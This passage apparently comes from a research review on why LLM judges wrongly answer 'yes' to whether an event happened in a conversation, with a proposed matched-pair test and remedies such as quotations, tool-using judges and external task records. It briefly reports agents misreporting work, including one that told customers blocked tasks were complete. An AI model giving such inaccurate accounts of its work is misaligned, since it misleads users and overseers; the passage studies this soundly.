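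In the yes/no version, no model correctly answered all the questions for even one case. That is a very strict standard, because each case had about 63 questions, many of them negated. Some labels are also debatable. For example, a story about suing a national chain is labeled a "courts" question, and "yes" is marked wrong for "Is this a consumer question?"

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on what follows from statements containing words such as "probably". In one item, models read that Savir is probably going to be at the party and must answer whether it is certain that he will be there. Answering yes treats a likely event as certain. The table shows how often five models accepted valid and invalid conclusions, and how often they said yes to two kinds of negated question.

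| Model | Valid conclusions accepted | Invalid conclusions accepted | "Is it incorrect/invalid...?": yes | "Is it not correct/valid...?": yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 2.0% | 18.1% | 56.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 35.2% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 13.0% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 11.3% | 23.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 97.0% | 82.7% | 88.2% |

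Sonnet leaned toward yes, while GPT-5.4-mini rejected a third of the valid conclusions. Across all the wordings, only nine of the 29 models did better than chance both when the right answer was yes and when it was no. Questions using "incorrect" and "not correct" have the same official answers, but Sonnet's share of yes answers was 61 percentage points higher with "not correct". "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like an invitation to agree, so some of these answers may be reasonable replies to an ambiguous question. The models also answered with little or no reasoning.

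Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a lean toward no instead. Five models first chose between two options, such as whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void", and then answered "Is this clause valid?" On the English tasks, GPT-4o chose the first option 63% of the time but answered yes to the equivalent question only 37% of the time. The other four models shifted the same way. The yes/no wording increased GPT-4o's correct rejections by 48% and its wrong rejections by 29%.

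Braun's English counts fit a tendency to reject whatever statement the question contains, which would lead to fewer false positives on event questions. When asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", GPT-4o answered "no", meaning "valid", 43% of the time, less than the original 63%. The other four models also chose "valid" less often in English, but no consistent pattern appeared in German or Polish. Braun concludes instead that models favour the word "no" whatever it means, because "no" also seemed common in answers to the "disagree" question, but the right baseline for those answers is how often the models originally chose "valid".

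None of these three studies asked whether an event occurred in a conversation. In the closest evidence, Huang and colleagues' judge accepted fewer clinical steps under a strict prompt, and Jhang's model was less confident when the conclusion spelled out the result. Both results show that wording matters, but neither study compared a question that names the event with one that doesn't.

### Training that rewards answering

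Another possible cause is that training rewards definite answers. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* article in which Kalai and colleagues attribute confident wrong answers to scoring that doesn't penalize them more than abstaining. The drop in abstention after reasoning training, described earlier, is consistent with this.

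Nguyen and colleagues studied how models choose internally between answering and abstaining. Just before a model wrote the first token of its reply, they took the highest score of any token that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that could begin an admission such as "Don't know". A positive difference, or margin, predicts that the model will answer, and this prediction matched what the models wrote 97.6% of the time.

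The experiment covered ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The questions came from three datasets, and the unanswerable ones included questions about passages that didn't contain the answer. The margin was usually higher for answerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had some internal information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the margin still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B.

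To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each feed-forward layer, the main components of a Transformer. They left the model unchanged and trained the gates to raise the margin for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates to close and, separately, to open. Components whose gates stayed open when pushed to close count as promoting answers, and those whose gates stayed closed when pushed to open count as promoting abstention. A median of 5.2% of components fell into either group. Those that promote answers tended to be in earlier layers.

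The researchers tested these roles by strengthening each group up to threefold. Strengthening the answer-promoting components made the models answer 42% of unanswerable questions, up from 30%, and decline 21% of answerable ones, down from 32%. Strengthening the abstention-promoting components lowered the first share to 20% and raised the second to 42%. Each change reduced one kind of error and increased the other, as the prompts in earlier experiments had.

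Removing the abstention-promoting components made the models answer more often, as expected. But removing the answer-promoting components also made them answer more often, changing 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% from answering to abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues infer that these components help the models tell answerable from unanswerable questions. If so, the components do more than push the models to answer, and the account in which a later correction fails to overcome an early push toward answering is too simple.

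A small classifier using the activity of these components made the right choice 81% of the time, 12.2 points better than the sign of the margin alone. It declined 13% of answerable questions, compared with 32%. The models' internal activity therefore contains information about when to abstain that their answers don't fully reflect.

Nobody appears to have tested this mechanism on event questions. The mechanism could help explain why a judge answers "yes" or "no" instead of replying that the conversation leaves the matter open, but not why the judge chooses "yes", since both count as answering. The experiments also don't show that training rewards created the mechanism, because Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the training.

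### Reasons written before or with the verdict

Writing a justification first could also make a judge overconfident. If the judge writes that the user followed the instructions, it may give a verdict and a confidence level that fit that sentence. Jain and colleagues had their judges write an analysis of each feedback item before classifying it, but did not test the judges without this step.

Hsiao made such a comparison on the source-checking tasks. Adding free-form reasoning to a prompt that already contained the warning changed the average calibration error by less than half a point, which could be due to chance, and bunched the confidence scores slightly closer together. Having the model argue for both answers before deciding raised the balanced accuracy of newer models by 0.6 points and lowered that of older ones by 1.0. The warning caused nearly all the improvement in calibration. These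 results give little support to the idea that writing reasons first is a major cause of overconfidence.

Decision models give a probability without writing anything, yet all eight in Lukassen and colleagues' study showed some bias, so verdicts can be biased without a written justification. No published experiment appears to compare reasons written before the verdict with reasons written after it on event questions. The closest test is Ma and Miyao's step-by-step prompt, which reduced false completions but specifically told the model to check whether the action had reached its end point.

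Written reasons may still help to identify errors. Ahtisham and colleagues tested this on the explanations that accompanied their 30,300 classroom labels. The models had to explain a label only when they found one of the six teaching moves, so the task was to separate true yes answers from false ones. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the words in 80% of the explanations and tested them on the rest. The best classifier predicted whether a label was right with 81.1% accuracy, 80.7% precision and 85.4% recall.

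The classifier would be a useful filter under either reading of the paper, which is inconsistent about whether recall refers to the correct labels or the wrong ones. If recall refers to the wrong labels, the classifier caught 85% of the false positives; if recall refers to the correct ones, the published figures imply that the classifier caught about 76%.

Both figures may be higher than they would be on new lessons. The researchers appear to have split the labels randomly, so explanations of the same remark by different models could be in both the training and test sets. The explanations also reveal which move the model chose, and some moves have far more false positives than others, so a classifier can partly succeed by learning which moves are more often false positives. When Ahtisham and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each move, the F1 score was 0.86 for pressing for accuracy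 but only 0.48 for pressing for reasoning, the move with the lowest precision in Vanacore and Kizilcec's tests. F1 also depends on how common each class is, which may explain part of the difference.

Explanations of wrong labels were usually longer and contained more hedging words, such as "might", and more words such as "think". Explanations of correct labels contained more causal words, such as "because", but the difference (0.18 versus 0.12 per 100 words) is too small to help with a single explanation. The best classifier's F1 score was above 0.85 for explanations by GPT-5 and o3 but 0.75 for those by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose explanations of wrong labels may read more like its explanations of correct ones.

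## Kinds of error, a test for each, and remedies that have been tried

A language model can wrongly answer "yes" for several reasons. When judging whether a user made a backup before an update, one model might treat "ok, will do" as a report that the backup took place, and another might infer the backup from the fact that the user installed the update. Fixing one of these errors may not fix the other, so a test should measure them separately.

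The table lists ten kinds of error. In every version of the conversation, the assistant has told the user to back up the phone to a computer before installing an update, and the judge has to answer "Did the user back up the phone to the computer?"

| Kind of error | What the conversation contains instead of a completed backup | Correct answer | Evidence that models make the error |
|---|---|---|---|
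| Instruction taken as the act | The assistant's instruction, then a question from the user about how long the update takes | Does not say | Plausible, unmeasured |
| Promise taken as the act | User: "Ok, will do." | Does not say | Plausible, unmeasured |
| Action under way | User: "I was backing it up when you messaged." | Does not say | Seven small models called 53 to 100% of such actions finished |
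| Failed attempt | User: "I was backing it up, but the cable came loose and I gave up." | No | The same models: 46 to 75%; GPT-4: under 5% for 19 of 20 actions |
| Unsupported claim | User: "The backup is done." The attached log shows none. | No | Judges barely separated false reports of success from true ones |
| Partial completion | User: "The photos are copied. I left out the messages." | No | 27 of 71 persistent false positives for one model, 5 of 18 for another |
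| Missed constraint | User: "I saved it to the memory card instead." | No | Also 27 of 71 and 5 of 18 |
| Wrong person acting | User: "My son backed up his phone last night." | Does not say | Seen in models and people, but no rate for judges |
| Topic merely discussed | User: "Does a backup include photos?" Assistant: "Yes." | Does not say | 3 to 17% of one model's yes answers |
| Later step taken to imply an earlier one | User: "The update is installed." | Does not say | Plausible, unmeasured in conversations |

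The figures for the seven small models come from Ma and Miyao, and the GPT-4 figure comes from Pruś and colleagues. The counts for partial completion and missed constraints come from Wang and colleagues and cover only the most persistent errors, so they don't show how often a judge accepts a half-finished task.

Unlike the other kinds of error, an unsupported claim can't be detected from the conversation alone. If a judge sees only a user's message that the backup is done, "yes" is a reasonable answer. To check the claim, the judge also needs the backup log, much as Advani's judges had tool results to compare with the agent's closing message.

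*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence on topics that people merely discuss. GPT-4o read 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source software, evaluated projects at the end of a probationary period. For each of six criteria, such as the quality of a project's mentoring, the model decided whether the email applied it to the project. One researcher checked 60 yes answers for each criterion and found two classes of error. In "meta-discussion" errors, the model answered yes when people argued about a criterion without applying it, such as whether a rule was really part of Apache policy. In "misinterpretation" errors, the model broke the criterion's written definition, for instance by treating someone's mention of being a mentor as a comment on the mentoring.

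Nobody appears to have measured how often judges take an instruction, a promise or a later step as proof that the act happened. All three cues appear in the original phone conversation, so a wrong answer there could be due to any of them. The closest result on later steps comes from Mohammadi's scripted support desk, where a judge told to check each step caught every refund that the agent had issued without the required eligibility check. But that judge read a short, orderly record of actions, which is easier to check than a user's loose account of an afternoon with a phone.

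The evidence on errors about who performed an action is also indirect. Finch and colleagues found cases in which ChatGPT-3.5 attributed a statement to the wrong speaker. In Rogers and colleagues' study, half of the human examiners' false claims attributed a real action to the wrong person.

### Building a test from matched pairs

The tester starts with conversations in which a log or other record confirms that the step took place. Conversations in which users really skipped the backup would be easier to collect, but those users may also have been in a hurry and written shorter messages, so a judge could score well by noticing the hurry. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *AJ-Bench*, a test of judges that can use software tools. In their recordings of computer agents, successful runs usually had fewer steps than failed ones, so they chose some long successes and some short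 failures to keep judges from relying on length.

The tester then makes one copy of each conversation for each kind of error, replacing the report of the backup with a line from the table. Ma and Miyao's paired sentences are a useful example because they include cases in which "yes" is correct. The tester should also reword the report in the original conversation. Otherwise only the negative versions contain edited text, and a judge might react to the editing.

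The rest of the conversation has to fit the change. If the assistant originally replied "Great, now that it's saved, install the update", the edited copy still implies a backup, so the tester could shorten the reply to "Next, install the update". The tester also has to remove a remark such as "good thing I have that copy", even if it comes twenty turns later. Fox and colleagues' experience with clinical notes suggests that many copies will fail at this stage. The report that the update is installed should stay only in the copies that test the inference from a later step, or every copy will test two things at once. For a fair comparison, each kind of copy needs a version of the original with the same later text.

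At least two people should label every version "yes", "no" or "the conversation does not say", without knowing whether it is an original or a copy and without seeing a judge's answer. In the Apache study, the auditor read the model's reasons while checking its labels, and Dunivin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased some decisions toward the model's view. If the labelers disagree about a version, the tester should set it aside and report the number of such cases for each kind. Many disagreements about partial backups, for example, would mean that the question needs to define "backup" more clearly.

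Each judge then answers the question in positive and negative form, in separate sessions: "Did the user back up the phone to the computer?" and "Did the user fail to back up the phone to the computer?" If the conversation contains no information about a backup, the correct answer to both is that the event can't be determined from the conversation. A judge that answers yes to both is agreeing with whatever the question states, and one that answers no to both is rejecting it. Questions such as "Is it not true that...?" are best avoided because even people interpret them differently.

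The judge has the same three options as the human readers and gives a probability for its answer. A "yes" to the first question on a negative version is a false positive. A "no" when the conversation doesn't mention a backup is also wrong, but the tester should count it separately because it doesn't claim that the user made one. The originals are as important as the copies, since a judge that always answers "does not say" is useless even though it makes no false positives. One simple score counts a pair as correct only if the judge answers "yes" to the original and not to the copy. A judge that always answers "yes" or always abstains scores 0%, and one that answers "yes" to a random half of the conversations scores 25%.

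A small experiment in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) shows why the matched originals are needed. Judges checked whether answers relied on outdated clauses of a document. After a change in the wording of the record, the model Gemma flagged 41% of the faulty answers, up from 31%, but it also flagged 48% of the matched correct answers. The increase alone therefore does not show that Gemma got better at telling faulty answers from correct ones. The faulty answers involved only nine clauses, and the paper does not claim that the wording had an effect.

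The main result should be a false-positive rate for each kind of error, next to the true-positive rate on the originals, because a single overall rate depends on the mix of copies. If a judge accepts 40% of promises and 2% of conversations that merely discuss backups, its overall false-positive rate is 21% when the two are equally common and about 6% when nine in ten negatives are mere discussion. For a judge that gives probabilities, the tester can also report what share of false positives and of correct yes answers had a confidence of 95% or more.

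### How many conversations the test needs

A judge that makes no errors on a small test may still have a substantial false-positive rate. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent negatives is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If a judge makes no errors on 100 negatives, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 20 negatives it could be 14%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 negatives with no errors.

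When the judge makes some errors, the Wilson interval gives a 95% range for the true rate. With *p* as the observed rate and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

If a judge makes five errors on 100 negatives, its true error rate could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 11%. For the same observed rate of 5%, the range is about 1 to 24% with 20 negatives and 3 to 8% with 300. A test with 100 negatives spread evenly over ten kinds has only ten of each, and a judge that makes no errors on those ten could still have a true error rate of 26% for that kind. Such a test can find a severe weakness, but it can't show that a judge is free of any particular kind of error.

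These formulas assume independent cases. If the tester makes ten copies of one conversation, an odd phrase in it may affect the judge's answer to all ten. Making one copy of each kind from 100 different originals avoids this within a kind, since no two of its copies share a source. The full design has 1,000 copies and at least 100 originals, which comes to 2,200 questions per judge and, with two readers, 2,200 human readings. Any overall rate still has to account for originals shared across kinds, for example by resampling each original together with all its copies instead of resampling single copies.

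Comparing two judges takes fewer cases if both read the same ones, because only the cases where exactly one judge is wrong affect the comparison. Suppose judge A alone makes a false positive on 12 copies and judge B alone on three. If the judges were equally prone to error, each of these 15 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 3.5% of the time (the exact McNemar test).

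### A second pass over the yes answers

Remedies that add little computation have not worked well. Stricter wording and prompts about unfinished actions made some models reject more true events, and removing an agent's closing message helped little. Statistical corrections adjust a total but don't show which answers are wrong. A model could also reread every case in which the first judge answered yes, though this takes more computation.

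Dunivin and colleagues did this for four of their six reasons. Initial testing on 120 emails had suggested that GPT-4o was accurate enough. In that test, 78% of its yes answers for comments on mentoring were right, but going by the published figures, there were only nine. In the audit of 60 such answers from the full set, 47% were right. Across the six reasons, between 8% and 53% of the audited yes answers were wrong. The paper calls this share the false-positive rate, but it is one minus the precision.

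For the second pass, GPT-4o received the email, the definition and the first answer's justification. The prompt described the two error classes and included an instruction to overturn a yes only if no valid justification remained. The researchers had to repeat that instruction because the model tended to reject an answer as soon as one of several justifications failed. They also added warnings for two of the reasons. The table shows the results on the audited emails, with counts calculated from the published rates.

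| Reason | Wrong yes answers | Removed | Correct yes answers | Wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with Apache's culture | 16 | 12 | 44 | 3 |
| Mentoring | 32 | 27 | 28 | 7 |
| Compliance with policy | 12 | 7 | 48 | 0 |
| Technical and market relevance | 28 | 21 | 32 | 2 |

Overall, the second pass removed 67 of 88 wrong answers (76%) and 12 of 152 correct ones (8%). It missed five of the 12 errors on policy, where much of the difficulty was distinguishing debate about a rule from a statement that a project had followed it. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers used the same audited emails to identify the error classes and to test the prompt. In an evaluation that added 150 randomly chosen emails, F1 rose by 0.04 to 0.25, but the estimates again relied partly on the audit.

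The second pass added only about 2,800 calls to nearly 19,000 here because the first had answered yes only 15% of the time. A step that most people complete would need proportionally more calls. At a base rate of 90%, the invented judge from the start answers yes in 915 of 1,000 conversations, and a second judge would have to reread all of them. With the error rates from the Apache audit, it would remove about 46 of the 60 false positives but also about 68 of the 855 correct yes answers, so overall accuracy would fall. At a base rate of 10%, it would remove about 411 of 540 false positives and only seven or eight of 95 correct yes answers, and precision would rise from 15% to about 40%. Whether the loss at the higher base rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong "yes" does compared with an unnecessary check.

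*MEvince* (2026), a system that matches statements in malware reports to a catalogue of attack techniques, showed a similar trade-off on a smaller scale. Its verification step removed 25 false positives and three correct matches, but precision rose only from 36.6% to 38.4%. In one report, the first model inferred from a statement that attackers had stolen data that they had used a particular kind of transfer protocol, which the statement did not mention. The verification step rejected this match, but its reason was that the technique had ranked low in the initial search.

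*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds the second look into a judge of screen recordings. One model picks the milestones of a task and states a goal for each, another verifies them, a reviewer looks for gaps in the evidence, and a final judge decides. The researchers tested it on 1,409 recordings (700 successes and 709 failures), then removed or changed one part at a time. The counts below are calculated from their published precision and recall for the largest model.

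| Design | Failures accepted, of 709 | Successes rejected, of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, with a critical reviewer | 45 | 124 |
| Reviewer gives suggestions instead | 77 | 95 |
| No reviewer | 103 | 81 |
| No stated goal for each milestone | 115 | 70 |
| No final judge: every milestone must pass | 4 | 665 |

Adding the critical reviewer prevented 58 false positives but caused 43 more successful runs to be marked as failures. The researchers accepted this because they use the verdicts as training rewards, where they consider false positives especially harmful. Stating a goal for each milestone prevented even more false positives and caused even more successful runs to be marked as failures.

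Requiring every milestone to pass nearly eliminated false positives but also rejected 95% of the successes. Agents often make a mistake, correct it and finish the task. A user whose first backup fails may also succeed on the second attempt. A checklist for event questions therefore has to test whether the backup eventually finished, not whether every attempt worked.

### Requiring a quotation

Another remedy is to require the judge to quote the part of the conversation that supports its "yes". A program can then check that the quotation appears in the conversation, and a person can read the quotation instead of the whole exchange.

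The most direct test is in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), where a judge compared answers with a source text and listed defects. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each defect reduced false defects by 14%, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and lowered recall by only half a point. No method in the paper improved precision with a smaller loss of recall.

For an event question, the equivalent is to require the judge to quote the conversation when it answers that the event took place. Requiring a quotation for a missing step would probably backfire, because the judge would have nothing to quote and might not report the omission. No published study appears to have compared judges' answers to event questions with and without this requirement, so the size of the benefit for those questions is unknown.

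*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested how well models judge whether legal citations support the claims attached to them. A prompt that grounded the check in the cited page helped models catch more bad citations, but it also raised the share of good citations they rejected by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points. A text search could have caught some of the bad citations that models still accepted. When a model accepted one of the harder bad citations and the claim contained a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time.

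Models also quote inaccurately. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026), a model judged statements about contracts and quoted its evidence. Every quotation was word for word in only 59.7% of its verdicts. Two kinds of training raised this to 70.1% and 72.9%. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports that 90.12% of 5.4 million quotations used as evidence for facts about plants and animals matched the source exactly. Some of the mismatches came from the way the database stored quotation marks, so a check that requires an exact match can reject genuine evidence.

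*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a program that enforces stricter rules. The program ignores differences in spacing and quotation-mark style, then drops any quotation that isn't one continuous passage of at least two words and eight characters. A separate model also has to confirm that the quotations cover the whole claim. The minimum length would suit chat poorly, because it would accept "ok, will do" as evidence that a backup was made but reject "Done".

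If a judge answers yes and quotes "ok, will do", the text search finds the quotation, but the answer is unsupported because the quotation shows only a promise. The answer is also unsupported if the judge quotes the assistant's instruction or the user's report that the update is installed. A second check is therefore needed to determine whether the quoted words establish the event. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) has such a check for clinical claims. The prompt tells the checking model to use only the quotation as evidence and to decide whether a claim exaggerates a point in the quotation or adds one that isn't there. The model must also treat the original question as context, not evidence, which is useful for event questions because the question itself names the event. By these rules, "the user backed up the phone" adds a completed action to a quotation that contains only an intention.

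Checking a quotation in isolation can also cause errors. "Yes, all finished" is evidence that the backup finished only if it answers a question about the backup, so the quotation should include that question. Huang and colleagues' clinical judges also did worse when they were given only extracted passages.

### Judges that inspect the environment

A judge with access to the phone or the backup service doesn't have to rely on anyone's account of what happened. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi and colleagues replayed an agent's recorded actions to recreate the final state of a computer, then let a judge open files, query databases or look at the screen. For web research, the judge could visit pages itself. The test has 516 recordings of 155 tasks. With tools, the average F1 score rose from 59.0% to 72.4% for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5% to 77.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

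The improvement for DeepSeek came mainly from recognising more successes.

| Task | Failures accepted, no tools | Failures accepted, tools | Successes rejected, no tools | Successes rejected, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 44% | 41% | 30% | 17% |
| Deep web search | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |
| Files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| Databases | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
| Slides | 11% | 11% | 54% | 21% |
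| Documents | 39% | 28% | 25% | 17% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |

Averaged over the seven types of task, DeepSeek's false-positive rate fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share of successes it rejected fell from 33% to 15%. On deep web searches, tools made it accept far more results, right or wrong. GPT-5 mini's average rates fell more evenly, from 37% to 26% for false positives and from 42% to 29% for rejected successes. The sets for documents, spreadsheets and slides have only 24 to 42 recordings each, so a few verdicts can change their rates considerably.

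A judge with access to the evidence can still misuse it. Of DeepSeek's errors on file tasks, about 56% came from misreading what the tools returned, 37% from drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence, and only about 5% from not calling a tool. In one case, an agent had to move all duplicate files to a new folder but left one copy of each behind. The judge found these copies and considered that the instruction might require moving every copy, but it accepted the agent's more lenient reading as "defensible".

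Another false positive occurred even though the judge's reasoning was correct. An agent had to find a particular mathematics paper and rename the file, but it read 51 papers and renamed none. The judge looked for the renamed file, confirmed that it didn't exist and wrote that the agent had not created it, but the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of space before giving its final verdict or that the software picked up an earlier, incorrect output. It is therefore useful to read some of the judge's explanations when counting false positives, since a software fault can be mistaken for a model error.

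*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sends a second agent to check the phone after the first has attempted a task. A general model first identifies what would prove success. For "take two photos", it might have the second agent find the newest pictures in the gallery. The general model then compares the second agent's findings with a summary of the original run. Finding a photo is easier than taking one, and in one benchmark the checking agent completed 66.7% of such searches, compared with 53.6% of ordinary tasks.

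Without checking on the phone, the judge made false positives in 7.7% of all runs and wrongly rejected successes in 3.4%. Simple checks lowered false positives to 2.6% but raised wrong rejections to 7.9%, so accuracy barely changed. Better-planned checks brought the two figures to 1.7% and 6.9%. When the agents also summarised their findings as separate claims for the model to compare, both figures were 3.4%, and repeated checks lowered both to 2.6%. The percentages are consistent with about 116 runs, so 2.6% would be three runs, and most of the differences between the later designs would be only one or two runs. The overall drop in false positives, from about nine runs to three, is more convincing.

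The full method costs $0.063 per task, compared with $0.010 to $0.017 for four judges that only read the recording. The published costs of planning the checks and comparing the claims add up to $0.063, so this figure appears to leave out the cost of running the second agent. Dai and colleagues argue that better verdicts can offset their cost in training by reducing the number of runs needed.

A judge that operates the phone can also cause the event it is looking for. If it opens the backup screen and taps "Back up now", the log will then show a backup. Dai and colleagues prompt the checking agent never to report the results of its own actions, and prompt the final judge to discard any such reports. Read-only access to the log would be safer. A user may also make the backup after the conversation but before the judge looks, so the question should specify whether it means by the end of the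 conversation or by the time the judge looks.

### Keeping the record outside the conversation

If a program records each step when it happens, nobody has to work out later from the conversation whether it took place. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this with simulated purchasing projects. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asked an agent to do steps out of order, cancelled one of them and sometimes mentioned a finished step again. The agent carried out a step by writing a line with the step's code and the current work-order number. A program marked the step as done only when it found a valid line, and ignored any statement that the work was finished.

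The researchers compared four ways of using such a record. A project counted as a success only if the agent carried out every requested step at the right time and repeated none without permission. Without extra reasoning, Qwen3-235B succeeded on 38% of 128 ten-step projects when it had only the conversation, and on 55% when it also had an accurate checklist. The rate was 84% when the program supplied what the record implied at each turn, such as that a step was already done, and 98% when the program also blocked actions that conflicted with the record. With reasoning switched on, the four rates were 80%, 80%, 88% and 95%.

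These figures measure how well an agent acts, not how well a judge answers event questions. The agent's most common error when it had only the conversation was to repeat finished work, which is closer to a false negative. The design is still relevant because the program determines what has happened from receipts, which a promise or a confident report can't produce. Displaying the correct answer wasn't enough in one project, where the agent repeated a step that the checklist marked as done.

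Errors in the record can themselves cause false positives. When Zhang, Kweon and Han corrupted the record at random, the success rate with blocking fell from 98% to 72% at an average of about 0.8 errors per project, and to 41% at about 1.9. A single false "done" entry made the project fail wherever it occurred, because the program then blocked a step the agent still had to do.

Matching can also fail. Each turn needs another model call to work out which step the user means, which adds to the cost. Matching was almost perfect on the test's standard phrasing. When a different model reworded the requests, matching was still about 98% accurate, but the success rate fell from 92% to 58% with instructions alone and from 100% to 78% with blocking. If the model matched a request to the wrong step, the program could report the work as already done, and the agent would skip it.

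Judges can accept false records just as readily. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested two models with a record that falsely marked a current clause as replaced. The models flagged eight and nine of nine correct answers, respectively, up from four and six without the record. The nine answers concerned only three clauses, so the result suggests a risk but is not a reliable measure of its size.

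Blocking also led to messages that would have misled the customer. In 70 of the 86 cases where the program refused an action by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the agent's message still presented the work as complete, although the record correctly showed that it was not. Notifying the agent within the same turn prevented such messages in all 89 refusals of a follow-up run and did not change the success rate.
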